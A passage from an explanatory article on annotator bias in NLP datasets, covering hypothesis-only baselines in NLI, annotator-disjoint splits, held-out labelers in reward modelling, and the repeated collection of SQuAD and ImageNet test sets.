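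These figures alone don't show that the instructions caused the pattern, because some tasks naturally lead to certain questions. Parmar and colleagues therefore ran a small experiment in which graduate students wrote questions for two of the tasks, with or without examples in the instructions. For questions about how long events last, 68% followed the "how long" pattern when the students saw examples, and 38% when they didn't. For the QUOREF task, 32% of questions followed that task's own pattern with examples, and 8% without. The experiment had only 10 participants, so the percentages are imprecise, but the direction was the same in both tasks. "How long" remained common without examples, as one would expect for questions about duration.

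The same instructions can still yield different proportions of questions that follow their pattern. In ROPES, another reading comprehension dataset, the proportion was 74.1% among the training questions but only 20.7% among the 203 test questions.

Parmar and colleagues also found that models did somewhat better on questions that followed the pattern. After training on all the data, a smaller version of the language model T5 averaged 56.4 on those questions and 52.4 on the rest. A larger version averaged 54.8 and 53.4, on a slightly different set of tasks. A pattern such as "how long" at the start of a question doesn't reveal the answer, whereas an NLI artifact such as "nobody is" at the start of a hypothesis very nearly reveals the label.

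### Datasets made in other ways

If artifacts come from asking people to write a sentence for a given label, datasets made in other ways should have fewer of them. Poliak and colleagues ran their hypothesis-only model on ten datasets, which they divided into three groups. People wrote the hypotheses in the "elicited" datasets, but only labelled automatically assembled pairs in the "judged" datasets. The "recast" datasets were converted from other language tasks with little human involvement.

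| Dataset | How it was made | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Majority-class baseline | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | 69.0% | 34.3% | 34.7 |
| MultiNLI (matched, development set) | elicited | 55.5% | 35.5% | 20.1 |
| SciTail | judged | 66.6% | 60.0% | 6.5 |
| JOCI | judged | 62.6% | 57.3% | 5.4 |
| SICK | judged | 56.9% | 56.9% | 0 |
| MPE | judged | 42.4% | 42.4% | 0 |
| ADD-1 | judged | 85.3% | 85.3% | 0 |
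| SPR | recast | 86.6% | 65.4% | 21.1 |
| FN+ | recast | 61.1% | 57.5% | 3.6 |
| DPR | recast | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0 |

The pattern mostly fits the expectation, but SPR is a clear exception. Its hypotheses have forms such as "X was sentient", and the model correctly predicted that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false, using knowledge about experts and campaigns rather than a writer's habit. In FN+, the signal seems to be grammar, because an automatic procedure had swapped words in existing sentences and the non-entailed results were often ungrammatical ("That is the road the system works"). A high hypothesis-only score therefore isn't always due to annotators.

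Tsuchiya compared SNLI with SICK, which also draws on descriptions of everyday photos. Crowdworkers wrote SNLI's hypotheses, while SICK's sentences came from applying hand-written rules to existing ones. A naive Bayes classifier that saw only the hypothesis gained 29 points over the baseline on SNLI and none on SICK. Tsuchiya suggested that how the sentences were written might explain the difference.

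But SNLI also has far more data than SICK. Tsuchiya's model had 549,367 training pairs for SNLI and 4,500 for SICK, and it labelled all but 8 of SICK's 4,927 test pairs as neutral, the most common label. That could mean SICK's hypotheses contain no clues to the label, or that 4,500 examples weren't enough to learn them. A fairer test would train the model on a random 4,500 pairs from SNLI.

### Hypotheses written by language models

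In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) replaced all of SNLI's writers with three language models from 2023: GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They gave each model the original crowdworkers' instructions and had it write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises and all of its development premises. To check the labels, they read 300 pairs from each dataset. They agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, 89.7% of Llama's and 83.7% of Mistral's, compared with 92.7% for SNLI. They dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels.

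They then trained a BERT-based hypothesis-only classifier on each dataset and tested it on all four:

| Trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

Each language model's hypotheses revealed more about their labels than the human writers' hypotheses did. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those it wrote. One likely reason is that each model's dataset has, in effect, a single writer, whereas SNLI mixes the habits of about 2,500 people. The models also reused words from their instructions, including "couch" in Mistral's contradictions and "catch" in Llama's neutral hypotheses.

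The cues transferred better between the language models' datasets than from those datasets to SNLI. A classifier trained on Llama's hypotheses, for example, scored 70% on Mistral's and 81% on GPT-4's, but 58% on SNLI. The difference was small for the classifier trained on GPT-4's hypotheses, which scored 68% on Mistral's and 65% on SNLI.

The classifier trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses. GPT-4 resembles the hypothetical writer C, whose heavier use of a cue also raised the score. The classifier trained on GPT-4's data scored 96% on that data but 65% on SNLI. Moving between the same two datasets can therefore raise or lower a cue-based model's score, depending on which one it was trained on.

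This is weak evidence about new human writers. The language models may have been trained on SNLI and learned its patterns. Proebsting and Poliak had hoped to check for this by including models with public training data, but the ones they tried couldn't write accurate entailments.

### A low score doesn't mean a clean dataset

Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial versions of SNLI. In one, they made three copies of every example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model is given the same sentence with three different labels, so it can't beat chance, but a model that also gets the premise can read the label there.

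A premise-only model would detect that trick, so in another version they added a code word to each sentence, and only the combination of the two words identified the label. For example, A in the premise meant entailment if the hypothesis contained B, contradiction if it contained F, and neutral if it contained D. Both partial-input models fail on such data, but a full model can solve it without understanding either sentence.

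Feng and colleagues also found a milder version of the problem in the real SNLI. When they gave a hypothesis-only BERT model the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had got wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". Similar training examples had children smiling at a camera, so the model correctly answered "contradiction". They call this an artifact because the extra word looks useless to a human reader. One could object that people usually do smile for cameras, so the answer is a reasonable guess about the world, though still not an inference from the full premise.

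SICK may be a real example of a dataset with artifacts that the hypothesis-only test misses. The test found none, but Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that negation and word overlap between the two sentences strongly predict SICK's labels. A hypothesis-only model can't measure overlap because it sees only one of the sentences.

### A high score doesn't mean that full models ignore the premise

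A hypothesis-only model can use only cues in the hypothesis, while a model trained on both sentences may use the premise instead. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of methods for finding weaknesses in NLI data and models, takes above-chance partial-input scores as a sign that models learn to exploit the cues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of how well AI judges find errors in other systems' work, takes the stricter view that such a score shows only that a cue exists.

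Gururangan and colleagues looked for evidence that models exploit artifacts by dividing each test set in two. They called an example "Easy" if fastText labelled it correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "Hard" otherwise. They then tested three models that take both the premise and the hypothesis as input. The best, DIIN, scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on Easy and 72.7% on Hard. On matched MultiNLI it scored 77.0% overall, 87.6% on Easy and 64.1% on Hard. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts.

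The gap is consistent with that conclusion, but it doesn't show how heavily the models rely on these cues. FastText scores 0% on Hard by construction, so a model that used only the same cues would score close to zero. DIIN must therefore rely largely on the premise to reach 72.7%. The Hard examples may also be difficult for other reasons, since mislabelled and ambiguous pairs are likely to end up there.

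Later models narrowed the gap. Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on the same Hard examples from SNLI. It scored 82.7% on them and 91.7% overall, which implies about 96% on Easy and a gap of about 13 points, compared with about 21 for DIIN. They also built a more difficult subset in which every strong cue points to the wrong label. In one example, a man with "no chest hair" puts his head through a toilet seat. The correct label is entailment, although "no" usually signals contradiction. RoBERTa scored 75.8% on this subset and 98.9% on examples in which every cue points to the right label.

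Tsuchiya tested models trained on both premise and hypothesis after replacing every word of the premise with a symbol for an unknown word. One model scored 66.0% on examples that Naive Bayes could solve from the hypothesis and 33.7%, about chance, on the others. Tsuchiya inferred that the models weren't really doing inference on the easier examples. But the model could only use the hypothesis in this test, so the result shows that it had learned cues in the hypothesis. It doesn't measure how much the model relied on those cues when it could read the premise.

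In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether full-input models use the premise when the hypothesis contains a cue to the label. They took examples that a partial-input model had labelled correctly and edited the premise to change the correct label, so that the cue in the hypothesis now pointed to the wrong one. Full-input models could still follow the premise, even against a strong cue. The researchers concluded that partial-input tests are useful for examining data but can't show that a model trained on the data ignores the premise.

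Román Jaimes's results suggest that models often use the premise, but not consistently. He chose 468 SNLI validation examples containing strong cue phrases and had a language model edit each premise so the label changed. In one original premise, two boys are jumping on a trampoline, and the hypothesis "The boys are outside" is an entailment. Adding "inside" to the premise makes it a contradiction. An ordinary ELECTRA-Small model trained on SNLI labelled 81.6% of all the examples correctly, but got both versions right in only 63.5% of the pairs. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer to both versions, so it could never get both right.

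### What the score leaves open about new writers

Two datasets can have the same hypothesis-only score and be affected very differently by new writers. Suppose there are only two labels, contradiction and entailment, each making up half of the data. In one dataset, the instructions lead all ten writers to put "not" in 60% of their contradictions and none of their entailments. In the other, each of the ten writers uses a different favourite word in the same proportions. A hypothesis-only model can learn one word from the first dataset and ten from the second, and it will score 80% on a random test set from either.

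For each dataset, ten new people write a test set under the original instructions. The first group also uses "not" in 60% of contradictions, so the model's score stays at 80%. The second group has ten new favourite words that the model has never associated with contradiction, so it labels everything as entailment and scores 50%.

SNLI probably contains both shared habits, like "is sleeping", and apparently personal ones, like "tall human". Its hypothesis-only score can't show how much each kind contributes, because the researchers didn't split the training and test data by writer. To find out, they would have to test a model on hypotheses by writers who are absent from its training data.

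## Testing on writers the model has never seen

An annotator-disjoint split puts different writers in the training and test sets but keeps almost everything else the same, including the instructions, the kind of source text and the period of collection. A difference in accuracy therefore can't come from a new genre or crowdsourcing platform.

A model might do worse on a new writer's examples because they are harder for any model, or because it has learned other writers' habits that the new writer doesn't share. Only the second is annotator bias. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers can add some of the new writer's examples to the training data or test a model that has never trained on any of the dataset's writers.

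### Does it help to know who wrote an example?

Geva and colleagues first tested whether giving a model the writer's identity improves its predictions. They trained BERT-base, the smaller standard version of BERT, on each of their three datasets, with and without the writer's identifier at the start of every example.

| Dataset | Accuracy without identifier | Accuracy with identifier | Gain in points | p-value |
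|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 82.9% | 84.5% | 1.6 | 0.0000005 |
| OpenBookQA | 52.2% | 56.4% | 4.2 | 0.018 |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.6% | 55.3% | 1.7 | 0.12 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the identifier had no effect. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. MultiNLI's gain is the smallest but the most certain, because the dataset is so large.

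In MultiNLI, the writer's identifier alone is almost useless for predicting the label, because every writer had to write one hypothesis for each label. It can only help in combination with the text. For example, "not" might be strong evidence of contradiction when one writer uses it but no evidence when another does. The 1.6-point gain therefore shows that MultiNLI's writers differ in how their wording relates to the label.

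The gain from an identifier may understate annotator bias, because the identifier adds little if the model can already recognise the writer from the text. Geva and colleagues tested whether a model can do this by training BERT to identify the five most productive writers in each dataset, with a sixth category for everyone else. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the model finds most of a writer's examples and rarely attributes other people's examples to that writer.

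CommonsenseQA's top writers were easy to recognise, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91. The score for OpenBookQA's most productive writer, who wrote 24% of the examples, was 0.8. In MultiNLI all five scores were below 0.5, which the paper describes as a struggle. But a classifier that guessed at random in proportion to each writer's output would score only about 0.1 for the most productive MultiNLI writer and less for the others. A score somewhat below 0.5 could therefore still reflect a recognisable style.

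The model could identify a writer by subject matter as well as style, because its input also included the premise or the question's subject matter. Someone who worked mostly on one MultiNLI genre would be easier to identify for that reason alone.

### Results of the annotator-disjoint splits

Geva and colleagues then built two kinds of annotator-disjoint split. In one, they held out all the examples by one of the five most productive writers and trained on everyone else's. In the other, they held out the examples by a group of five people who had each written relatively little. They made five splits of each kind for each dataset and compared each result with a random split of the same size, because holding out a writer who produced a quarter of the data also leaves less to train on.

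The differences below are in accuracy points, and a negative number means the model did worse on the unseen writers. The last column is calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Dataset | Held-out writers | Difference from a random split | Examples held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | one productive writer | −2.5, −3.0, +2.9, +0.8, +4.6 | 9,700 to 38,600 |
| MultiNLI | five less productive writers | +2.5, −1.1, −4.6, −1.5, +0.5 | 6,000 to 7,200 |
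| OpenBookQA | one productive writer | −0.9, −13.5, −5.8, +8.2, +3.1 | 360 to 1,310 |
| OpenBookQA | five less productive writers | −14.7, −19.4, −12.4, −13.7, −23.3 | 44 to 131 |
| CommonsenseQA | one productive writer | +4.2, +7.7, −2.8, −3.8, +1.6 | 1,200 to 1,900 |
| CommonsenseQA | five less productive writers | −9.5, +6.5, −6.1, +1.6, +1.8 | 44 to 100 |

The paper's clearest finding is that accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points on questions from OpenBookQA's less productive writers. Each of those tests is tiny, and with 44 questions and an accuracy near 50%, sampling error alone is about ±15 points. But accuracy fell for all five groups, by 16.7 points on average. If the groups don't overlap, the sampling error of that average is only about ±5 points, so the loss is very probably real.

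It's less clear that unfamiliarity with the writers caused the drop. The model hadn't trained on OpenBookQA's productive writers either when it was tested on them, yet it lost only 1.8 points on average and did better than on a random split for two of the five. Removing the most productive writer, who wrote nearly a quarter of the dataset, lowered its score by less than a point. One possible explanation is that people who wrote only a few questions were less practised and wrote harder or less clear ones.

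For CommonsenseQA's less productive writers, the standard deviations over repeated runs were between 7 and 11 points, as large as the differences being measured. These five results are therefore very weak evidence.

The differences on MultiNLI are smaller but measured much more precisely, because each test contains thousands of hypotheses. If the examples were independent, results for groups of 6,000 would differ by less than a point. Their standard deviation is 2.6 points, as one would expect if examples cluster by writer. But on average, new writers made almost no difference. The model lost 0.8 points on the five groups and gained 0.6 on the five productive individuals.

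If a researcher recruited five new people to write a MultiNLI test set, the model's score could fall by nearly five points or rise by more than two, depending on who those people were.

### Harder examples or unfamiliar writers?

To separate difficulty from bias, Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% or 30% of a held-out writer's examples into the training set, and removed the same number of other examples to keep its size constant. They argued that seeing a few of the writer's examples in training should raise accuracy if the model had been unfamiliar with the writer's habits, but shouldn't help much if the examples were simply hard.

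On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all five productive writers. This took few examples, since even 30% is only about 110 to 130 questions for four of OpenBookQA's five writers.

The gains extend to writers on whose examples the model had already scored higher than on the random split, such as the CommonsenseQA writer with a difference of +7.7. That person's questions must have been both easy and unfamiliar, and their easiness hid the accuracy lost to unfamiliarity. Comparing accuracy on new and old writers can therefore miss annotator bias.

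The same procedure changed almost nothing on MultiNLI. For the most productive writer, 10% is nearly 3,900 hypotheses, which should be plenty for BERT to learn that person's habits. Geva and colleagues concluded that the differences between writers in MultiNLI are mostly due to the difficulty of their examples. They suggested that the dataset's size and more even distribution of work make models less sensitive to individual writers.

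This is compatible with the small gain from identifiers. MultiNLI's writers have personal habits, but training examples from hundreds of other writers probably contain most of those habits, and the rest affect accuracy by a point or two at most.

The large gains on the two question-answering datasets may come partly from the model learning content as well as the writers' styles. OpenBookQA's writers based each question on a given scientific fact, and CommonsenseQA's writers connected two given concepts. If one person wrote several questions about the same fact or concept, moving some of them into training would also teach the model something about the answers to the rest. Ruling this out would require a split that keeps facts and concepts separate as well as writers.

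A few examples can also make a hard type of question easier for a model. Suppose one writer likes questions that depend on a double negative. A model may do poorly on these at first and improve quickly after seeing thirty. This improvement would count as annotator bias in the experiment, even though the questions are hard for a reason unrelated to any spurious cue.

Geva and colleagues moved examples only for the productive writers, not for the groups of less productive writers on whose OpenBookQA questions accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points. The paper therefore has no evidence separating bias from difficulty for its largest losses.

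### The exclusive writers of Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues followed the 2019 recommendation for part of the test set of ANLI, their adversarial dataset. They report accuracy on all 3,200 test examples and, separately, on ANLI-E, the subset by "exclusive" writers, who wrote none of the training examples.

XLNet is another pretrained language model from the same period, and FEVER is a fact-checking dataset that the researchers converted to NLI. They also trained all of the models on SNLI and MultiNLI.

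| Model | Additional training data | Full test set | Exclusive writers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | none | 19.8% | 19.9% | +0.1 |
| BERT | ANLI round 1 | 35.0% | 34.2% | −0.8 |
| BERT | ANLI rounds 1 and 2 | 44.6% | 43.2% | −1.4 |
| BERT | all of ANLI | 50.5% | 46.3% | −4.2 |
| BERT | FEVER and all of ANLI | 49.3% | 44.2% | −5.1 |
| RoBERTa | none | 31.1% | 31.4% | +0.3 |
| RoBERTa | FEVER | 32.8% | 33.7% | +0.9 |
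| RoBERTa | FEVER and ANLI round 1 | 35.8% | 36.8% | +1.0 |
| RoBERTa | FEVER and ANLI rounds 1 and 2 | 43.7% | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| RoBERTa | FEVER and all of ANLI | 53.7% | 49.7% | −4.0 |
| XLNet | FEVER and all of ANLI | 55.1% | 52.0% | −3.1 |

Nie and colleagues call the differences negligible and conclude that their models don't rely too much on annotators' writing styles. The differences were negligible for the models that had never trained on ANLI, but the models trained on all three rounds scored 3 to 5 points lower on the exclusive writers. That is a large drop for this table, where RoBERTa beats BERT by 4.4 points on the full test set with the same training data.

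The pattern is what annotator bias would produce. A model that has seen none of ANLI's writers treats everyone in the test set as equally unfamiliar. Once it trains on the main group of writers, it improves more on their test examples than on those by strangers. Subtracting the difference before ANLI training from the difference afterwards gives an estimate of this effect:

familiarity effect = (53.7 − 49.7) − (32.8 − 33.7) = 4.9 points

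for RoBERTa with FEVER, and 4.3 points for BERT without it.

The reported differences also understate the contrast between the two groups of writers, because the full test set includes the exclusive examples. If a share f of the test set is by exclusive writers, then

accuracy on the other writers − accuracy on exclusive writers = (full − exclusive) / (1 − f)

The paper doesn't give f. For BERT trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and all of ANLI, with its difference of 4.2 points, three possible values give these results:

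| Share by exclusive writers | Exclusive examples | Gap between the two groups | 95% sampling error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 320 | 4.7 points | ±5.8 |
| 25% | 800 | 5.6 points | ±4.0 |
| 50% | 1,600 | 8.4 points | ±3.5 |

The gap could be chance if there are only a few hundred exclusive examples, but it would be hard to dismiss if there are 800 or more. The margin of error would be larger if only a handful of people wrote those examples. The agreement between BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet doesn't rule out chance, since an unlucky selection of examples would affect all three.

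The scores give some evidence against another possible explanation, that the exclusive writers contributed more to the later, harder rounds. BERT trained on SNLI and MultiNLI was the opponent in round 1, so it gets every round 1 test example wrong, and it scores about 29% on each of the other rounds. Its score on a mixture of rounds therefore depends almost entirely on the share from round 1. Its score of 19.9% on the exclusive writers' examples implies a round 1 share of about 31%, the same as in the full test set, if their later examples are about as hard for this model as everyone else's.

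The balance between rounds 2 and 3 could still differ, but it matters less. Even replacing every round 2 example in the exclusive part with one from round 3 would lower the score by only about 0.9 points for BERT trained on all of ANLI, and 1.4 for RoBERTa.

A difference in difficulty between the two halves of the test set is harder to rule out. The models without ANLI training are a poor control for it. Writers chose these examples because BERT or RoBERTa got them wrong, so the control models score at or below the 33% expected from guessing, and scores that low can't show which half is harder. A strong model that had never trained on ANLI would be a better control.

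Even if annotator bias explains the whole gap, most of what the models learned from ANLI carried over to new writers. Training on all three rounds raised BERT's accuracy by 30.7 points on the full test set and 26.4 on the exclusive part. For RoBERTa with FEVER, the gains were 20.9 and 16.0. So the claim that models don't "over-rely" on individual style is defensible, but the difference is too large to call "negligible".

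### New people choosing the labels

Most recent annotator-disjoint tests use people who label existing text, so they involve labelling shift rather than covariate shift. They provide only indirect evidence about writers, but they are larger and show more clearly what happens when a model learns about individuals.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, trained models to predict which label a particular person would choose, using five datasets with more than 50 labelers each. In one split, the same labelers appeared in both the training and test sets. In the other, 70% of the labelers were in the training set and the remaining 30% were in the test set.

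Researchers compared a BERT model given only the text with one also given learned representations of each labeler. One representation was a vector for the individual, and another summarised the labels that person had given to other examples.

| Task | Text only, known labelers | Text only, new labelers | With labeler representations, known labelers | With labeler representations, new labelers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
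| Hate speech | 75.1% | 74.9% | 75.8% | 74.2% |
| Emotion | 63.0% | 62.9% | 69.9% | 62.0% |
| Humour | 54.3% | 54.3% | 53.9% | 53.5% |
| NLI (CommitmentBank) | 40.8% | 40.8% | 44.4% | 40.3% |
| Sentiment | 47.1% | 43.9% | 64.6% | 37.9% |

The text-only model did about as well on new labelers as on known ones in four of the five tasks, including NLI. On sentiment, it scored 3.2 points lower on new labelers. The true loss may be small, because the test set for known labelers has only about 1,400 sentiment ratings, which gives a sampling error of about ±2.6 points.

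On sentiment, the model with labeler representations scored 17.5 points higher than the text-only model for labelers seen in training, but 6 points lower for new labelers. A model that relied on recognising who wrote each example could show a similar drop on new writers.

Deng and colleagues also tried the simpler method of putting the labeler's identifier in the text, as Geva's team had done for writers. With BERT-base, this lowered accuracy on known labelers in all five tasks, by only 0.05 points on CommitmentBank but by more than 10 on hate speech. The amount of data per person doesn't explain the contrast with Geva's 2019 results, because the identifier lowered accuracy even on the emotion dataset, which has about 2,400 labels per person.

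Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *Beyond Demographics* with a newer language model, the open-weight Llama 3 8B. They trained it on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, covering five subjective qualities of a text, such as politeness and offensiveness. Adding an annotator identifier to the input greatly improved predictions for people who had appeared in training. Whether an identifier helps evidently depends on the model and the format, so a model may gain nothing from it even when its training data has strong annotator bias. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), which also adds identifiers in a study of values expressed in arguments, warns that an identifier alone may not capture the differences between annotators.

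Orlikowski and colleagues repeated each experiment with 30 random seeds and a split in which no labeler appeared in both the training and test data. As expected, identifiers barely helped with new labelers, since the model had never seen those identifiers. More surprisingly, age, gender, race and education didn't help either, although they had improved predictions for known labelers.

They traced that improvement to labelers whose combination of attributes was unique in the test set, so the attributes worked like an identifier. There was no consistent gain for people with common combinations, so the model had learned how particular individuals rate texts and very little about how groups do. Testing only on known labelers would have made it seem that the model understood demographic differences.

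These splits usually separate only the people. The same text can appear in training with one person's rating and in the test set with another's, both in this study and in the "author split" of *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025). This isolates the effect of a new person, but it makes the test easier than one with both new people and new texts, as a later collection round would normally have.

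### Held-out people in reward modelling

Reward models are a practical case of the same problem. Developers ask people which of two responses to a prompt they prefer, train a reward model to predict their answers, and use its scores to train a chatbot. If the reward model learned only the labellers' tastes, the chatbot might suit only them.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports an early test of this kind. The researchers divided about 40 contractors hired by OpenAI into five groups, trained reward models on data from four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted labelers' preferences with 72.4% (±0.4) accuracy for the training groups and 69.6% (±0.9) for the held-out group.

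The 2.8-point loss is small but larger than the stated errors. The training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predicted a training labeler's choice about as well as another training labeler's choice would have. A model could do little better without learning about individual labelers.

The researchers also hired a separate set of labelers from the same vendors, without giving them the screening test that the original team had taken. These labelers preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's by similar margins. This tests the finished chatbot rather than the reward model, and it is much easier to pass because the new labelers only have to rank the systems in the same order. The new labelers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the original ones did.

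Research on reward models that adapt to individual users has since used this kind of split routinely. *LoRe* (2025) defines "seen accuracy" as accuracy on new pairs of responses for users in the training data, and "unseen accuracy" as accuracy for users absent from it. The method still learns each unseen user's preferences from a few of their labelled examples. In that respect, it resembles the experiment in which some of a held-out writer's examples were moved into training.

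Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, compared eight methods on several datasets, two of which contain choices by real people. In Reddit TLDR, labelers compared summaries of posts, and in Chatbot Arena, users compared chatbots' answers. Three of the methods are enough to show the effect of testing on new users. Skywork V2 is an existing reward model whose scores don't depend on the labels in these datasets. The standard reward model learns one set of preferences for everyone, and PerSPL, their own method, adapts to each user. Each cell gives accuracy for seen users, then for unseen users.

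| Dataset | Skywork V2 | Standard reward model | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TLDR, 100 labels per seen user | 64.5% / 64.6% | 63.2% / 64.3% | 70.7% / 70.1% |
| Reddit TLDR, 150 labels per seen user | 64.5% / 64.6% | 64.4% / 65.2% | 70.9% / 70.3% |
| Chatbot Arena | 80.3% / 76.9% | 80.3% / 78.1% | 83.0% / 81.0% |

On Chatbot Arena, the standard model did 2.2 points worse on unseen users. Skywork V2, to which both groups were equally new, did 3.4 points worse on the same users, so their choices were apparently just harder to predict. After subtracting that difference, the standard model shows no loss from unfamiliarity. Without the Skywork comparison, the 2.2-point drop could easily have been mistaken for a failure to generalise to new people. The results vary by 1 to 3 points between random seeds, so none of these differences is precise.

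The Reddit result has a different weakness. When *One Adapts to Any* (2026) prepared the same dataset, it found only 40 labelers with at least 50 judgements and put half of them in the unseen group. Each labeler had contributed about 3,750 pairs, so the test measures accuracy on those 20 people very precisely but gives a much less precise estimate for labelers in general.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) avoids this with PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people around the world. Its split has 280 users for training, 65 for validation and 378 for testing, and the median user contributed only 22 pairs. Results from a test with that many people depend far less on who is in it. However, the researchers first filtered the data for users whose preferences a model could usefully learn. On Chatbot Arena, this left 131 of 13,383 people.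 Such a sample probably exaggerates how much an ordinary new labeler would differ from the old ones.

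## Repeating the collection with new workers

An annotator-disjoint split rearranges data that one group of people wrote in one period. A stricter test is to repeat the collection with the same instructions and new workers, then measure how well existing models do on the new items. Researchers can also have new workers relabel the old items, so that only the labels can change.

### Rebuilding SQuAD

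Miller and colleagues repeated a collection almost exactly when they rebuilt the test set of SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Each SQuAD example has a Wikipedia passage, a crowdworker's question about it, and an answer, which must be a continuous stretch of text from the passage. The usual score is F1, which measures how many words the model's answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "eleven children" and the model answers "eleven", it scores 67 out of 100, because the word it picked is correct but is only half of the reference answer.

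The researchers randomly chose 48 articles from the original team's list of 10,000 and used the versions that were online around June 2016, when SQuAD came out. They hired Mechanical Turk workers who met the original qualifications, gave them the original interface, instructions and time per task, and paid the original hourly rate, adjusted for inflation. As before, one worker wrote and answered up to five questions about a paragraph, and other workers supplied at least two more answers to each question.

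The new collection differed from the original in two details. It could not use Daemo, the platform through which the original team had reached its workers, because Daemo had since closed. Each task also covered at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article, because workers preferred smaller jobs.

Miller and colleagues then ran more than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard, each with the code and settings of its original submission. Scores on the old and new Wikipedia questions differed by 1.5 points on average, and by no more than 2.7 for 95% of the models. The ranking hardly changed. XLNet came first on both test sets, with 95.1 and 92.3, and BiDAF, a much weaker model, fell from 77.2 to 76.5.

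Even the 1.5-point drop may not be a failure to generalise. The researchers themselves answered about 1,000 questions from each test set, after practising on 500 others, and their average score fell from 95.1 on the original questions to 92.4 on the new Wikipedia ones. That drop was as large as the best model's, so the new questions were probably a little harder, or their reference answers a little less consistent.

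Chance may also have contributed, because the new test set's 7,938 questions come from only 48 articles, about 165 per article. An intraclass correlation of just 0.01 within articles would widen the reported error from ±0.6 points to about ±1.0.

The researchers also applied the same procedure to three other sources of text. The table gives the F1 points lost relative to the original test set.

| New test set | Average model | BERT | People |
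|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| New York Times articles | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| Amazon product reviews | 17.4 | 11.9 | 3.0 |

Subtracting the human loss from the average model's loss roughly corrects for difficulty. This leaves no loss on Wikipedia, 3.7 points on the New York Times, 11.1 on Reddit and 14.4 on Amazon. Each human score comes from about a thousand questions, so a point or two of these differences could be chance, but the differences on Reddit and Amazon are far larger than that.

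It isn't clear why the Reddit and Amazon datasets are so hard for models. About 20% of their questions required world knowledge to connect the question's wording with the passage's, compared with 8% in the original data. But Miller and colleagues found that differences in the kind of reasoning required explained almost none of the drop, and differences in answer type or sentence structure explained only a little.

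These results are the strongest evidence that a new pool of workers is not always a consequential shift. The new data was collected years after the original, so few if any of the same people can have taken part, and the models ranged from early neural networks to the best of 2020. The other three sources show that the experiment could detect a harmful shift. With the same instructions and the same kind of workers, models lost an average of 17.4 points on Amazon reviews but almost nothing on Wikipedia text. Geva's team had likewise found that new writers made almost no difference on average in MultiNLI.

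### What a question can't give away

A difference between SQuAD and NLI limits how far this result carries over. SNLI's writers worked from a label, which their wording can reveal, whereas SQuAD workers received only a passage. A question that begins with "How many" shows that the answer is a number, but the model still has to find the right number in the passage.

A SQuAD writer's habits therefore have less influence on a model's answers, so changing the writers affects those answers less. The equivalent experiment for NLI would give SNLI's original instructions and captions to a new group of crowdworkers. Proebsting and Poliak did this with language models instead of people, and the accuracy of a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI rose on one model's hypotheses and fell on another's. Results for new human writers would probably vary less, but we can't tell from the SQuAD experiment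 how much less.

Reusing the instructions also preserves any habits they cause. If workers in both rounds tended to reuse the passage's wording in their questions, a model that only matched words would do equally well on both test sets. The small drop in performance on new Wikipedia questions is evidence that SQuAD models don't depend much on the habits of particular workers, but they may still depend on shortcuts that work on both groups' questions.

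A new crowd is also an easier test than a few new workers, because personal habits tend to average out in a large pool, as the mixture model predicts. Limiting each task to five paragraphs probably spread the writing over more people. Scores on a test set written by five new workers could differ from those on the original by much more than 1.5 points, as they did with small groups of writers in MultiNLI.

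### ImageNetV2 and the noisy filter

A similar experiment on images had a very different result. ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into classes such as "goldfish" and "throne". To build it, researchers gathered candidate photos from the internet and asked Mechanical Turk workers to pick the ones that showed a given class. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* repeated this process with Flickr photos uploaded at around the same time as the originals, producing a new test set of 10,000 images called ImageNetV2. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new images.

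ImageNet's workers write nothing, but they influence the test set by deciding which photos get in. Each worker sees a grid of 48 candidates for a class and selects those that belong to it. The selection frequency of a photo is the share of workers who select it. The researchers built three test sets from one pool of candidates, each with a different rule for using this number:

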